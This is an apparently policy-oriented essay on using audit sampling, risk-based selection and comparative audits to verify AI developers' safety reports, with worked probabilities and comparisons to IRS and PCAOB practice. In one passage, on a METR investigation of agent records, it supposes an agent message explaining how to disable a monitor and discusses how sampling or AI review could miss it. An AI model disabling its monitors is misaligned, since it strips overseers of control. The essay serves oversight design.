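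Small samples can also lead auditors to reject good controls. If a control fails only 1 percent of the time, a sample of 59 still has a 45 percent chance of including at least one failure. An auditor who insists on a clean sample would incorrectly reject this control almost half the time. To allow one failure and keep the same 95 percent confidence, she would have to examine 93 items, which would reduce the chance of incorrect rejection to about 24 percent.

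### Sampling dollars instead of invoices

Errors in large invoices usually matter more than errors in small ones. In monetary unit sampling, the auditor draws individual dollars at random and examines the invoice that each dollar belongs to. An invoice for $10,000 is therefore 100 times as likely to be selected as an invoice for $100.

Consider the $1 million account with a tolerable misstatement of $50,000. If $50,000 of the recorded dollars are false, 5 percent of the dollars are faulty, and the calculation for controls applies again. The auditor needs 59 clean dollars for 95 percent confidence. The usual shortcut gives 60:

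$1,000,000 ÷ $50,000 × 3 = 60.

To select them, she divides $1 million by 60 to get an interval of about $16,667. She picks a random starting point in the first interval, say dollar 5,000, and takes every 16,667th dollar after that. The company's list might begin like this.

| Invoice | Amount | Dollars it covers | Selected dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4,000 | 1 to 4,000 | None |
| B | $12,000 | 4,001 to 16,000 | 5,000 |
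| C | $900 | 16,001 to 16,900 | None |
| D | $30,000 | 16,901 to 46,900 | 21,667 and 38,334 |

The auditor examines invoices B and D. Any invoice of at least $16,667 is certain to be selected, so the auditor always examines the largest items in full. Invoice C had about a 5 percent chance of being selected.

An invoice can also be partly wrong. Suppose the auditor finds that a selected invoice for $1,000 should have been $800. A fifth of its value is false, so she projects that a fifth of the interval it represents is false too, or about $3,300. This is far below $50,000, but the one $200 error is enough to make the sample inconclusive. A sample of 60 with no errors could rule out only a total error above about $50,000, and a common method of calculating that upper limit now gives about $56,000. Auditors who expect to find some errors plan for a larger sample from the start.

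The method is poorly suited to finding amounts that are too low. If a company records a $10,000 debt as $10, the entry is very unlikely to be selected, and a debt the company leaves out can't be selected at all.

### When the size of the population matters

A sample of 59 payments with no failures supports the same conclusion about 10,000 payments as about a million. In both cases, if 5 percent of all payments are failures, each payment drawn has about a 5 percent chance of being one, because removing 59 payments barely changes the proportion among those that remain.

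In a small population, each clean item the auditor removes noticeably raises the share of failures among the rest. Suppose one of 20 documents is faulty. After ten clean draws, the next draw has a one in ten chance of finding the fault, not one in 20. The formula (1 − rate)^n ignores this, so the auditor needs the hypergeometric formula, which gives the chance of finding exactly k faulty items:

P(k) = C(D, k) × C(N − D, n − k) ÷ C(N, n).

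Here N is the number of items in the population, D is the number of faulty ones, n is the sample size, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a clean sample, k is zero and the formula becomes

P(0) = C(N − D, n) ÷ C(N, n).

In the earlier example, a safety filter was off on four of March's 31 days. N is therefore 31, D is 4 and n is 10, which gives the 19 percent chance that an examiner misses all four days.

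The next table shows how many clean items an auditor needs for 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of a population are faulty.

| Items in population | Faulty items at 5% | Clean items needed | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 19 | 95% |
| 40 | 2 | 31 | 78% |
| 100 | 5 | 45 | 45% |
| 200 | 10 | 51 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 57 | 5.7% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 59 | 0.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 59 | 0.006% |

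A rule such as "check 10 percent" therefore works badly for both large and small populations. It would require 100,000 checks in the largest population and two in the smallest, and those two would find the one faulty item only 10 percent of the time. For very small populations, the auditor might as well examine every item. ISA 530 similarly cautions that sampling small populations is often less efficient than other ways to gather evidence.

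### How audit firms sample in practice

*Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed the sampling experts at six large international audit firms. To test controls, the firms' policies implied samples of 22 to 59 items, where 22 corresponds to 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 10 percent. To check amounts of money, most samples had between 10 and 100 items, and monetary unit sampling was the dominant method. All six firms required or encouraged their auditors to examine every item larger than the tolerable misstatement.

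Large firms can calculate similar sample sizes when they start from the same assumptions. The FRC asked seven firms to calculate the sample size for a high-risk population of £31.5 million, with a tolerable error of £1.2 million and no other evidence. Their tools gave between 71 and 79 items, and the shortcut above gives 79.

But auditors usually have other evidence, which they use to justify smaller samples. AS 2315 includes a model in which the overall risk of missing a material error is the product of four risks: that an error arises, that the company's controls miss it, that the auditor's other checks miss it, and that the sample misses it. Suppose the auditor wants an overall risk of 5 percent and assumes an error is certain to arise. If she thinks the controls would miss it half the time and her other checks would miss it 30 percent of the time, she can accept a 33 percent risk that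 the sample misses it, because 0.05 ÷ (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.33. For the $1 million account, she then needs only 22 selections instead of 60. If the other evidence is worthless, the real risk of missing the error is about 32 percent.

FRC inspectors found this mistake in several audits. Audit teams claimed more assurance from other work than they had obtained, usually without explaining why, and ended up with samples too small to support a conclusion. In two cases, they examined more items than necessary. The inspectors looked at only eight current audits, along with past findings, so the review can't show how common the problem is.

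The FRC's illustration of how firms combine evidence is also questionable. It shows an auditor reaching 90 percent confidence by adding 60 percent from tests of controls to 30 percent from a sample. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, the remaining risks of 40 and 70 percent multiply to 28 percent, so the auditor has only 72 percent confidence. To reach 90 percent, she would need a sample about four times as large. An auditor who followed the illustration literally would therefore examine far too few items, though it may simplify what the firms' tools do.

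Firms also use very small samples for controls that operate rarely. The seven firms' minimums ranged from 4 to 11 items for a weekly control, 2 to 4 for a monthly one and 1 to 3 for a quarterly one. If a weekly control failed in five weeks of the year, a sample of 11 weeks would miss all five failures 29 percent of the time, and a sample of four weeks would miss them 66 percent of the time. Samples this small are weak evidence on their own, so they are reasonable only if the auditor has other reasons to trust the control.

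Some weaknesses come more from auditors' habits than from the mathematics. Five of the six firms in the American survey allowed haphazard selection in tests of controls, though a spreadsheet can draw a random sample in seconds. Only one of those five required a larger sample to compensate. FRC inspectors found teams that had entered "random" in the firm's software and then picked items haphazardly. Other teams examined every item above half of the tolerable error without explaining why they had chosen that threshold. At smaller firms, inspectors regularly find auditors capping their sample sizes, according to *FRC’s thematic review of audit sampling*, a summary by ICAS, the Scottish institute of chartered accountants. A cap defeats the purpose of calculating a sample size, because it limits the sample most when the risk is highest.

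Auditors also dismiss errors too readily. ISA 530 lets an auditor leave an error out of the projection as an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances", after further work has shown with a high degree of certainty that the error is not representative. One firm told Christensen and colleagues that its teams treated errors as anomalies in less than half of cases, and that they didn't have to consult anyone outside the team to do so. Another firm banned the practice. One expert said teams sometimes ignore a small error because they don't realise how large it becomes when projected to the whole population.

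Some auditors now use computers to test every transaction instead of a sample, most often when auditing revenue. One British firm expects sampling of amounts to become a "last resort". But even the firms that rely most on these tools expect to keep sampling, because many clients' data are too poor for automated analysis.

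## Can sampling work when there are only a few developers?

A financial auditor can judge a million payments from a sample of 60. An AI regulator can sample the test results and logs inside one company the same way, but there are too few companies to sample the companies themselves. It is better to audit every developer and choose at random what to examine in each.

### Why drawing companies at random fails

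Suppose a regulator oversees six frontier developers, one of which files false reports. Each year the regulator fully audits two developers chosen at random. At best, it has a one-in-three chance of catching the dishonest one that year. If examiners miss half of the falsehoods in the reports they audit, the chance falls to one in six.

Repeating the draw every year improves the odds of picking the dishonest developer only slowly. The developer has a 30 percent chance of not being picked in three annual draws, and a 13 percent chance in five. By then, it will probably have replaced the models it lied about.

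If the two audited developers turn out to be honest, the regulator has learned almost nothing about the other four. Even if all four had lied, a random draw would pick the two honest developers 7 percent of the time, so the regulator can't rule out that possibility at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If one of the two audited developers had lied, the total number that lied could be anywhere from one to five.

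A very small sample can be informative when the units are nearly alike, but AI developers differ in their models, their staff and how seriously they take testing. Sampling would also save the regulator only $8 million a year, at the earlier figure of $2 million per audit.

### Drawing claims instead

Suppose six developers each submit a report containing 60 claims. Fully auditing two of the reports would take 120 checks. The regulator could use the same 120 checks to examine 20 randomly chosen claims from each of the six reports.

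Suppose the dishonest developer's report contains three false claims. The regulator misses them only if all three fall among the 40 claims it leaves unchecked, and the chance of that is

(40 × 39 × 38) ÷ (60 × 59 × 58) = 0.29.

Spreading checks across companies therefore gives a 71 percent chance of finding at least one false claim, compared with 33 percent for fully auditing randomly drawn companies. This assumes that examiners recognise any false claim they check. Both plans uncover one false claim on average, but the full audits find all three a third of the time and none otherwise, while the spread-out checks usually find one or two. Finding one is generally enough, because the regulator can then examine the rest of that developer's report.

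The next table gives the chance of finding at least one false claim in a report of 60.

| Claims checked | 1 false claim | 3 false claims | 6 false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 43% | 68% |
| 20 | 33% | 71% | 92% |
| 30 | 50% | 88% | 99% |
| 38 | 63% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 57 | 95% | Over 99.9% | 100% |

If three of a developer's 60 claims are false, the regulator must check 38 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If only one is false, it must check 57, so it might as well check all 60.

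All these figures are lower if examiners fail to recognise some of the false claims they check. If they recognise only half, the chance of exposing the developer with three false claims falls from 71 to 42 percent. Even if they checked all 60 claims, they would miss all three false ones one time in eight. Past a certain point, the regulator gains more by examining each claim better than by examining more claims.

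Checking 20 claims at each of six companies also costs more than checking 60 at each of two, because examiners have to learn the computer systems and agree on security arrangements at every company. If this doubled the cost of each check, the regulator could afford to check only ten claims per developer. Its chance of catching the developer with three false claims would then be 43 percent, still slightly better than the 33 percent chance from checking only two companies.

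Checking a random sample of claims deters a developer from exaggerating many of them, because each exaggeration raises the chance of exposure. It is weaker against a single, carefully chosen lie. In the earlier example, a developer gains $50 million by lying, but if caught it forfeits the gain and pays a $100 million fine. Lying stops being profitable once the chance of exposure reaches one third. If the report has 60 claims and one is false, checking 20 gives that chance, provided examiners never miss a false claim they check. If they miss half the time, the regulator has to check 40.

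### Test runs, log entries or days?

The regulator can also sample the records behind a claim, and the best sampling unit depends on how the claim could be false. The invented developer reported 12 correct answers out of 200 on a test about making a virus more transmissible, against a danger threshold of 40. If the model actually got 40 right, someone must have marked 28 correct answers wrong. An examiner who regrades 30 answers at random has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one of the 28, and will find about four on average. Four errors in 30, projected to all 200 answers, would raise the score to about 39, which is close enough to the threshold to justify regrading the whole test.

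A small sample of answers works here because the developer would have to falsify many answers to misreport the score by much. Sampling works much less well if the developer ran the test 20 times and left out the three runs in which the model crossed the threshold, because regrading answers from the reported runs would never reveal the omission. The examiner has to sample from a list of every run that anyone started. Even then, a random sample of ten of the 20 runs would miss all three dangerous ones 11 percent of the time. With so few runs, she should examine all of them.

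The chemical-weapons filter was off on four of March's 31 days, and an examiner who checked ten days at random would have had a 19 percent chance of missing the problem. Sampling individual requests can work better if the developer's logs record whether the filter screened each one. If traffic was even across the month, 13 percent of requests went unscreened, and the chance that a random sample of 59 requests would include none of them is less than 1 in 1,000.

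The examiner must spread those 59 requests over the month. If she took them all from one randomly chosen day, she would miss the problem 87 percent of the time. Requests on the same day pass through the same filter with the same settings, so after the first, the other 58 add very little information. Statisticians call this clustering, and an auditor who ignores it by treating the 59 requests as independent evidence will be far too confident.

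A shorter failure is harder to find. If the filter was off for two hours in March, a random sample of 59 requests would have only a 15 percent chance of catching it, and examiners would need about 1,100 requests for a 95 percent chance. If the log records the filter's status in a consistent form, a computer can check every entry and sampling is unnecessary. Examiners would still sample days for work that takes human time, such as reading configuration files and asking engineers what they changed. They should also use the log of the system that receives the requests, since a filter that is off may not write one.

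### Finding one message among 70,000

Developers' records can be too large for anyone to read. For its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined a single incident at OpenAI that lasted several days. It received more than 70,000 messages and files sent by AI agents, along with about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Its investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and the data was missing a small fraction of the activity.

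If a regulator drew 299 items at random from a store of 70,000 and found nothing wrong, it could say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent were faulty. That would be strong evidence about how often something goes wrong, and it would take only a few days' reading, but the store could still contain nearly 700 faulty items.

The sample is almost useless for finding a single decisive item, such as a message in which an agent explains how to disable a monitor. The chance that 299 draws include it is 299 ÷ 70,000, or 0.4 percent. For a 95 percent chance, the regulator would have to read 66,500 items.

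An imperfect search of everything is much better for this purpose. If an AI reader recognised such a message 80 percent of the time, running it over the whole store would give an 80 percent chance of finding the message. People could then check the AI reader by closely reading a random sample of a few hundred items it had passed and estimating how many faults it had overlooked. This would show whether the AI reader misses a common kind of fault, but not whether it had missed the one important message.

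### What to sample and what to examine in full

Sampling works for claims that can be seriously wrong only if many records are wrong, or where a small share of faults is tolerable. If a single record could disprove a claim, and the error would matter, the regulator needs to examine everything it can.

| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The model answered 12 of 200 questions correctly | Regrade a random sample of answers |
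| The filter blocked 98 percent of dangerous requests | Review a random sample of dangerous requests from the whole period |
| The filter was never off in March | Check every log entry by computer, and sample days for closer inspection |
| No test run crossed the danger threshold | Examine every run |
| The safety committee approved the release | Examine the minutes and interview the members |
| No critical safety incident occurred | Search all the available records |

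Financial auditors make the same division when they set aside key items before sampling the rest. An AI regulator with 20 checks might decide that 12 of a report's 60 claims concern dangerous capabilities, release decisions or serious incidents, and check all 12. It could then use the remaining eight checks on claims drawn at random from the other 48. If all 20 checks were random, any false claim would have a one in three chance of being checked. Under this division, a false claim among the 12 would certainly be checked, while the chance for any other false claim would fall to one in six.

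A developer could move its exaggerations into the other 48 claims, but they should do less harm there if the regulator has chosen the 12 key claims well. The regulator can also rotate a few claims on and off the key list without notice.

### Certain audits with unpredictable content

Under this design, the regulator audits every developer every year, so none can escape an audit altogether. Developers don't know in advance which of the ordinary claims the regulator will randomly draw or when its examiners will arrive, so they can't be careful only where they expect someone to look.

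Fixed selection rules make it easier for developers to take this kind of selective care. Engineering & Science (1986), a magazine of the California Institute of Technology, described a tax authority that announces it will audit everyone who reports an income below a cutoff and nobody else. People with higher incomes can then safely underreport down to the cutoff, while people below it tell the truth because they are certain to be audited. The authority therefore spends all its effort on people with no incentive to lie. Similarly, if an AI regulator announced that it would check only test scores below 10, a developer with a true score of 45 could report 11.

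The regulator draws its sample only after the developer has committed to its claims and records. The developer files its report with a numbered list of claims and the location of the evidence for each. At the same time, it gives the regulator a digital fingerprint of each record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. If the developer learned the draw before filing, it could correct the selected claims and leave the others false. Without the fingerprints, it could alter the records of the selected claims unnoticed before the examiners saw them. Fingerprints can't show whether a record was true when the developer made it.

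The date of an audit should be unpredictable too. If the regulator visits exactly once a year, on a random date, a developer visited in February knows it won't be visited again until January. To prevent this, the regulator can add a 10 percent chance of another visit every month, regardless of earlier visits. A developer visited in February would then have a 65 percent chance of at least one more visit by the end of the year.

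*Sequences of audits, tax compliance, and taxpaying strategies* (Kastlunger, Kirchler and colleagues, 2009) suggests that people may feel safe just after an audit. A regulator should therefore tell developers plainly that an audit this month doesn't lower the chance of one next month. It should also occasionally audit the same developer twice in quick succession.

Random timing is most useful for checking things that change quickly. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic in-depth reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture, extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of systems whose behaviour or settings change often. A surprise visit could show whether the filter running on a randomly chosen day matches the one in the report, but it would add little to a review of how a board is organised.

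Unpredictable audits burden honest companies, which have to keep their records ready for inspection all year. A visit could also interrupt staff dealing with an emergency. The regulator could then allow a short postponement, provided the developer immediately deposits fingerprints of the relevant records.

### Closer auditing after a violation

A regulator of six companies will deal with each of them year after year, so it can make future audits depend on past behaviour. Economists developed such schemes in the 1980s for authorities with small budgets. Greenberg's *Avoiding tax avoidance* (1984) sorts taxpayers into three groups. The authority audits a small first group fairly often, a large second group rarely, and a third group every time. If it catches someone in the first group cheating, it moves that person to the second. When it audits someone in the second group, it moves them back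 to the first if they were honest and permanently to the third if they cheated.

People in the second group tell the truth, despite rare audits, because one discovered lie would move them to the third group, where they would be audited permanently. Suppose the authority audits half of the first group and 5 percent of the second each year, and that everyone in the first group cheats while everyone in the second is honest. In the long run, about 9 percent of taxpayers will be in the first group and nobody will be in the third. About 9 percent of taxpayers will therefore cheat, and the authority will audit about 9 percent of returns. By auditing the second group even less often, the authority can reduce both cheating and audits further.

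The scheme depends on developers caring about how they will be audited many years from now. At an audit probability of 5 percent a year, a taxpayer in the second group waits an average of 20 years to get back to the first. A developer that expects the next two years to decide which companies survive may care little about audits in 2040. Examiners' mistakes are another problem. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, note that if the authority sometimes accuses honest firms, every firm eventually ends up in the third group. A tax authority could not afford that. A regulator of six developers could, but the developers would then have no better treatment to lose by breaking the rules, so the regulator should let them leave the group after several clean years.

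In 1988, Winston Harrington studied a simpler scheme for pollution control, with a lenient group and a strict group that faces more inspections and higher fines. A firm enters the strict group when an inspector finds a violation, and has a chance of leaving when an inspector finds that it has complied. Harrington showed an effect that economists call leverage, in which some firms in the strict group obey a rule even when obeying costs more than the expected fine, because they want to get back to the lenient group.

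Cason and Gangadharan tested the scheme on 114 students. In one version, complying cost 200 laboratory dollars each period. In the strict group, the computer inspected half of the time and the fine was 300, so the expected fine was only 150. The game had a 90 percent chance of continuing after each period, so a participant in the strict group who always violated the rule could expect to lose 1,500 in all. If passing an inspection gave a 90 percent chance of returning to the lenient group, complying in the strict group and violating in the lenient one had an expected cost of about 877. If the chance of return was 10 percent, the same strategy cost about 1,737, so always violating was cheaper.

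The students responded in the predicted direction, but much less sharply. In the strict group, they violated the rule 37 percent of the time when the chance of return was high and 49 percent when it was low, whereas the theory predicted zero and 100 percent. In the lenient group, they violated it almost 90 percent of the time in both versions.

Leverage gets some compliance out of firms that would otherwise never comply, but it does so by letting firms cheat while they are in the lenient group. In theory, firms in the version with a high chance of return would spend 69 percent of their time in that group, violating the rule throughout. A regulator might accept this for minor pollution when it has no money for more inspections, but it shouldn't for a safety report's claims about biological weapons, especially when it can afford to audit every developer properly.

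It is also unclear how far the theory applies outside the laboratory. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) shows that Harrington's results may not hold when firms differ and the regulator doesn't know what compliance costs them, as is normal with AI developers. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study of American pulp and paper mills, which found that regulators did inspect violators more often for the next three to six months. They also cite a study of Canadian petroleum storage sites, where inspections deterred later violations only slightly. *Regulatory dealing* suggests a different reason why firms often comply when expected penalties are low, which is that the agency overlooks some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere.

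After finding a violation, an auditor of AI developers may do better to check the developer's earlier reports than its future ones. Cason and Gangadharan describe a 1993 experiment by James Alm and colleagues that compared these two responses to cheating found in a random tax audit. When the authority audited future returns, people could cheat until caught and then report honestly until the extra audits ended. When it audited earlier returns, they couldn't avoid further penalties by behaving well afterwards, and compliance was higher. Checking the past is often impossible with pollution, which regulators can't measure a year later, but they can re-examine a developer's test records from last year if the developer has kept them. A developer that had repeated the same lie in eight quarterly reports would then risk eight fines instead of one.

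### Comparing developers with one another

A regulator can also compare this year's reports to decide which developers to examine more closely. *Environmental compliance through endogenous audit mechanisms* (Gilpatric, McKee and Vossler, 2009) considers an industry in which firms report their own pollution and the regulator can audit only some of them. In a "tournament", the regulator ranks the firms and audits those that seem to have disclosed the least. Under a "yardstick" rule, a firm's chance of being audited depends on how its report compares with the average of the other firms' reports.

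In theory, both rules lead to more disclosure than random audits do. They can even work when random audits would be too rare to make anyone comply, because a firm that discloses much less than its competitors is likely to be audited. Their later article, *Regulatory enforcement with competitive endogenous audit mechanisms* (2011), adds that such rules have some advantages over rules based on a firm's past record. The regulator doesn't need to have caught anyone before, which is useful in a new industry.

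*Regulatory Performance of Audit Tournaments and Compliance Observability* (Cason, Friesen and Gangadharan, 2014) describes the laboratory test closest to the AI industry, at least in group size. It put 120 students into fixed groups of five for 25 rounds. Each student chose an output of up to 40 units and then reported a figure for it, paying for every unit reported. A computer inspected two of the five students. In some groups it chose them at random, and in others it estimated each student's output, with an error of up to 17 units either way, and inspected the two with the largest gaps between estimate and report.

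Under random inspection, a student had a 40 percent chance of being inspected no matter how much she hid. Under the comparative rule, hiding one more unit than the others raised her chance by about three percentage points. Misreporting fell to about a third of its level under random inspection, mainly because students hid less, rather than because many more reported honestly. Most still underreported under both rules.

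Random inspections became less effective as students gained experience. The share of students who hid their entire output rose from under 9 percent in the first five rounds to over 35 percent in the last five, and they did this more often just after an inspection. The amount inspectors uncovered was a misleading measure of success. They found an average of 15 hidden units per student under random inspection and fewer than six under the comparative rule, because students hid less under the comparative rule.

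*Competitive vs. Random Audit Mechanisms in Environmental Regulation* (Goeschl, Oestreich and Soldà, 2021), an experiment with 131 participants, also found that competitive audits led to more truthful reports than random ones. In later work, Oestreich and Soldà found that competitive audits, unlike random ones, can also use what firms know about each other's emissions. AI developers probably know a good deal about each other, since they can test each other's public models and hire each other's staff.

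The laboratory regulators had a rough independent estimate of the truth, which let the computer compare each report with the output behind it. An AI regulator may lack such an estimate, but it could get a similar one by running a short test of its own on every new model. Without one, it could compare the reports only with one another. It would then audit a developer whose model really was safer than the rest and overlook one that had copied the industry average.

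A regulator will tend to choose which developers to audit by comparing their reports, even if it never adopts a formal rule for doing so. *The double dividend of relative auditing*, a study of corporate tax enforcement, observes that a company reporting low profits looks suspicious when its competitors report high ones. If audits depend on suspicion, each company's chance of an audit depends on what the others report. Developers would probably work this out quickly and take care not to look unusual.

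### When a few companies coordinate

Comparing developers works only if they compete to look honest. If all six understate their models' dangers by the same amount, none stands out, and the tournament picks two to audit more or less at random. A yardstick rule could do worse, because it might trigger hardly any audits when all the reports are alike, unless the regulator has set a minimum.

The developers may be able to coordinate without a secret agreement. In a tournament, one company's candour raises the others' chance of an audit, so they have a reason to discourage it. They could all adopt the same generous way of interpreting test results and defend it as an industry standard. Because developers publish part of what they report, each could easily see whether another had departed from it. Six developers can maintain such an understanding more easily than 600.

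Experiments confirm that collusion is a real risk but don't show how large it would be. *Collusion under Yardstick Competition* warns that collusion can undermine schemes that compare firms, and argues that it is more likely when firms would earn little by competing. *Communication, cooperation and collusion in team tournaments* notes that competitors who can talk to each other may agree to make less effort. The students in Cason and colleagues' experiment stayed in the same groups for 25 rounds, which gave them time to develop a tacit understanding, yet under the comparative rule they misreported only about half as much as the theory predicted. Unlike AI developers, however, the students couldn't talk to each other.

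The independent estimate helps here too. If the regulator's own tests show that all six models are more dangerous than reported, it can ignore the ranking and examine every company more closely, even though none stands out.

Gilpatric, Vossler and Liu (2015), in *Using competition to stimulate regulatory compliance*, used both comparisons between firms and their past compliance by having firms compete to avoid closer auditing in future. An AI regulator could do something similar while keeping a minimum level of checking for every developer. However good a developer's record, the regulator would fully examine its key claims and check a random sample of the rest. Past violations and suspicious comparisons with other developers could only add to these checks. If the regulator normally checked 20 of 60 claims at random and doubled this to 40 for a developer it had caught lying, its chance of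 selecting at least one of three new false claims would rise from 71 to 97 percent.

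## How are other industries with only a few large firms audited?

A government that oversees only a few large firms usually uses size to decide which ones to examine, and examiners then choose what to look at inside each firm. The table compares four such arrangements.

| Firms | Number | How often | Who examines them | What examiners choose inside the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest US corporations | Nearly 600 with assets of $20 billion or more | Formerly most years, now about one year in three | IRS staff | Items on the tax return that look risky |
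| Large audit firms | About 14 | Every year | PCAOB inspectors | Audits of particular clients, mostly by risk and some at random |
| Largest online platforms in the EU | About two dozen services | Every year | Private auditors hired by the platform | Controls, decisions and data for each legal duty |
| Largest US banks | Eight of global importance, and some others | All year | Government examiners | Loans, trades and controls, mostly by risk |

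### The largest American corporations

In the 1960s, the IRS began auditing its largest and most complex corporate taxpayers every year, under what became the Coordinated Industry Case program. *Taxpayer Behavior Under Audit Certainty*, by Ayers, Towery and Seidman, describes how an audit team spent much of the year at the company's main place of business. The team included a manager, field agents, industry specialists and experts in subjects such as engineering and excise taxes. The IRS gave each company points on seven criteria, including its receipts, its foreign assets and the number of industries it worked in. A company with 12 points or more entered the program, so it couldn't avoid an audit by filing a return that looked innocent.

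The IRS replaced this programme in fiscal 2019, starting with returns filed on 2017 forms. IRS's *Large Corporate Compliance program (LCC)* describes the change as a move from continuous audits towards audits based on risk. According to the IRS manual *Large Corporate Compliance Program* (2024), a computer scores large corporations' returns as they arrive, and an algorithm sorts those with at least 15 points into categories. The audit team receives a recommended action for each return and needs a director's approval to do anything else. The team then looks for items that may contain a material error. The published parts of the manual mention no random selection of either companies or items.

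The largest corporations now face far fewer audits, as figures from IRS's *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025* show.

| Tax year | Returns from corporations with $20 billion or more in assets | Share audited |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 398 | 72% |
| 2017 | 430 | 64% |
| 2019 | 472 | 49% |
| 2021 | 512 | 36% |

By September 2025, the IRS had opened audits of 22 percent of 570 returns for 2023. That share will probably rise, because the agency normally has three years to act. The new programme is unlikely to explain the whole decline, since the IRS also had fewer resources for audits.

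The remaining audits still involve a lot of money. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Corporate Audits Remain High-Impact Despite Lower Audit Counts and Smaller Year-End Workforce* (2026) reports that the IRS closed 281 audits of these corporations in fiscal 2025 and recommended $8.6 billion in additional tax, or about $31 million per audit. But the companies disputed about $7.4 billion in the audits closed that year. In 1994, GAO found that the IRS had historically collected only 22 percent of the additional tax that auditors recommended under the old programme. It concluded that the law was too complex and ambiguous for anyone to determine the proper amount of tax a large corporation owed.

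An AI regulator should expect similar disputes over claims that rest on judgement, for example that a model's safeguards are adequate. It should expect fewer disputes over a claim that the model answered 12 of 200 questions correctly.

The fall in coverage has also left the IRS less able to estimate how much tax large corporations fail to report. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Closing the gap* (2007) explained that the agency audited so many of them that it could make up for the lack of a random sample by calculation. That approach was more reasonable when the IRS audited seven returns in ten than it is now, when it audits about one in three and chooses those for their apparent risk. For tax year 2021, the IRS left about 328 of the largest corporations' returns unaudited, and auditing even 20 of those at random would give it some idea of how much unreported tax it was missing.

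Random audits would also help the IRS test its selection formulas. TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax, recommended that the IRS reduce the number of large-company audits that lead to no change in tax and test new formulas on the returns it was already examining. But, as with individual returns, testing a formula only on targeted audits can't reveal a scheme common among the returns the IRS doesn't audit.

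Some companies choose to join the IRS's Compliance Assurance Process, which began in 2005. They open their records during the year and try to settle questions with the agency before filing their returns. Applicants need at least $10 million in assets and must not be under investigation or in litigation that would limit the IRS's access to their current tax records (IRS, 2025). For tax year 2025, 119 companies took part.

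*Tax Uncertainty and Voluntary Real-Time Tax Audits* (Beck and Lisowsky, 2014) found that companies with moderate reserves for tax they might later owe were more likely to volunteer for real-time audits than those with very small or very large reserves. Companies with small reserves have little to discuss with the IRS, and those with large reserves may not want it to look closely. An AI regulator could offer a similar service by agreeing with a developer, before a release, on how to describe an ambiguous test result. This would prevent some honest disagreements, but the developers with the most to hide would probably stay away.

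### Does a certain audit make a company more cautious?

The old IRS programme let researchers study companies that knew they would be audited. Economic theory yields opposing predictions about how such companies behave. One is that they claim fewer doubtful tax benefits, because examiners will probably challenge them. The study by Jeffrey Hoopes and his colleagues gives some support to this prediction, though it concerns audit probabilities well below 100 percent.

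Mills and Sansing (2000), in *Strategic Tax and Financial Reporting Decisions*, make the opposite prediction. A public company reports one profit figure to its shareholders and another to the IRS, and they predict that the IRS is more likely to audit a transaction that makes the IRS figure lower than the shareholder figure. Suppose a company spends $10 million on a computer system. It deducts the full cost from its taxable income this year, but spreads the cost evenly over five years in its public accounts. Its taxable income this year is then $8 million lower than the profit it reports to shareholders. Their tests on IRS data supported the prediction.

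A company that hopes to avoid an audit therefore has a reason to keep the two figures close. Ayers and colleagues point out that this reason disappears once the audit is certain. The company might then claim everything it can and bargain with the examiners afterwards, as the high earners in Minnesota may have done.

Ayers, Seidman and Towery (2019), in *Tax Reporting Behavior Under Audit Certainty*, tested these predictions with confidential records of which companies were in the programme. They matched each of 405 companies that first entered it between 2000 and 2011 with a similar company outside the programme, and with another that had been inside for at least four years. Their main measure was the tax a company calculated on its original return, before examiners changed anything.

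Entering the programme had no detectable effect on the tax that companies reported or on the cash they paid in tax as a share of their profits.

However, companies that entered set aside more money for tax they might later owe on that year's claims, even though they reported no more tax. Their managers may have learned from the examiners that some claims were weaker than they had thought. Or they may previously have counted on nobody checking, although accounting rules require them to assume that the IRS will examine every claim.

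The researchers' 2015 summary reported larger settlements for companies in the programme and concluded that the programme raised money mainly through enforcement. The published version instead concludes that the programme had no greater deterrent or enforcement effect than the IRS's standard way of choosing and auditing large companies.

The study measures the effect of moving from a possible audit to a certain one. It doesn't show that audits of large companies are useless, because the IRS also audited many of the companies outside the programme. Even a company certain of an audit could still hope that a doubtful claim would go unnoticed, because examiners might not check that particular transaction. The IRS chose companies for the programme mainly by size and complexity, not at random, and matching may not have removed every difference between the groups.

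Many tax disputes are about arguable readings of the law, while a false safety report may contain invented facts. A developer that knew it would be audited would probably worry more about having fabricated a test score than about having interpreted one generously. The yearly audits in Illinois may therefore do little by themselves to make developers more cautious about borderline claims.

### Inspections of audit firms

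Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom in which auditors had approved false accounts. The board inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and smaller firms at least once every three years. According to a PCAOB release on its 2024 inspections, the yearly group consisted of six firms from global networks and eight others. The six include the "Big Four" (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers), whose clients make up about 80 percent of the American stock market by value.

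Inspectors select some of the firm's audits and check whether the firm gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, but they don't audit the clients again. They usually concentrate on a few areas of each audit, such as revenue. The board picks most of the audits because they seem risky and some at random, and the firm has no say in the selection.

In 2025, inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) reviewed 64 audits at each Big Four firm. According to the PCAOB (2026), three of Deloitte's audits fell into the most serious category, in which the firm lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion when it signed. The board adds that such a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong.

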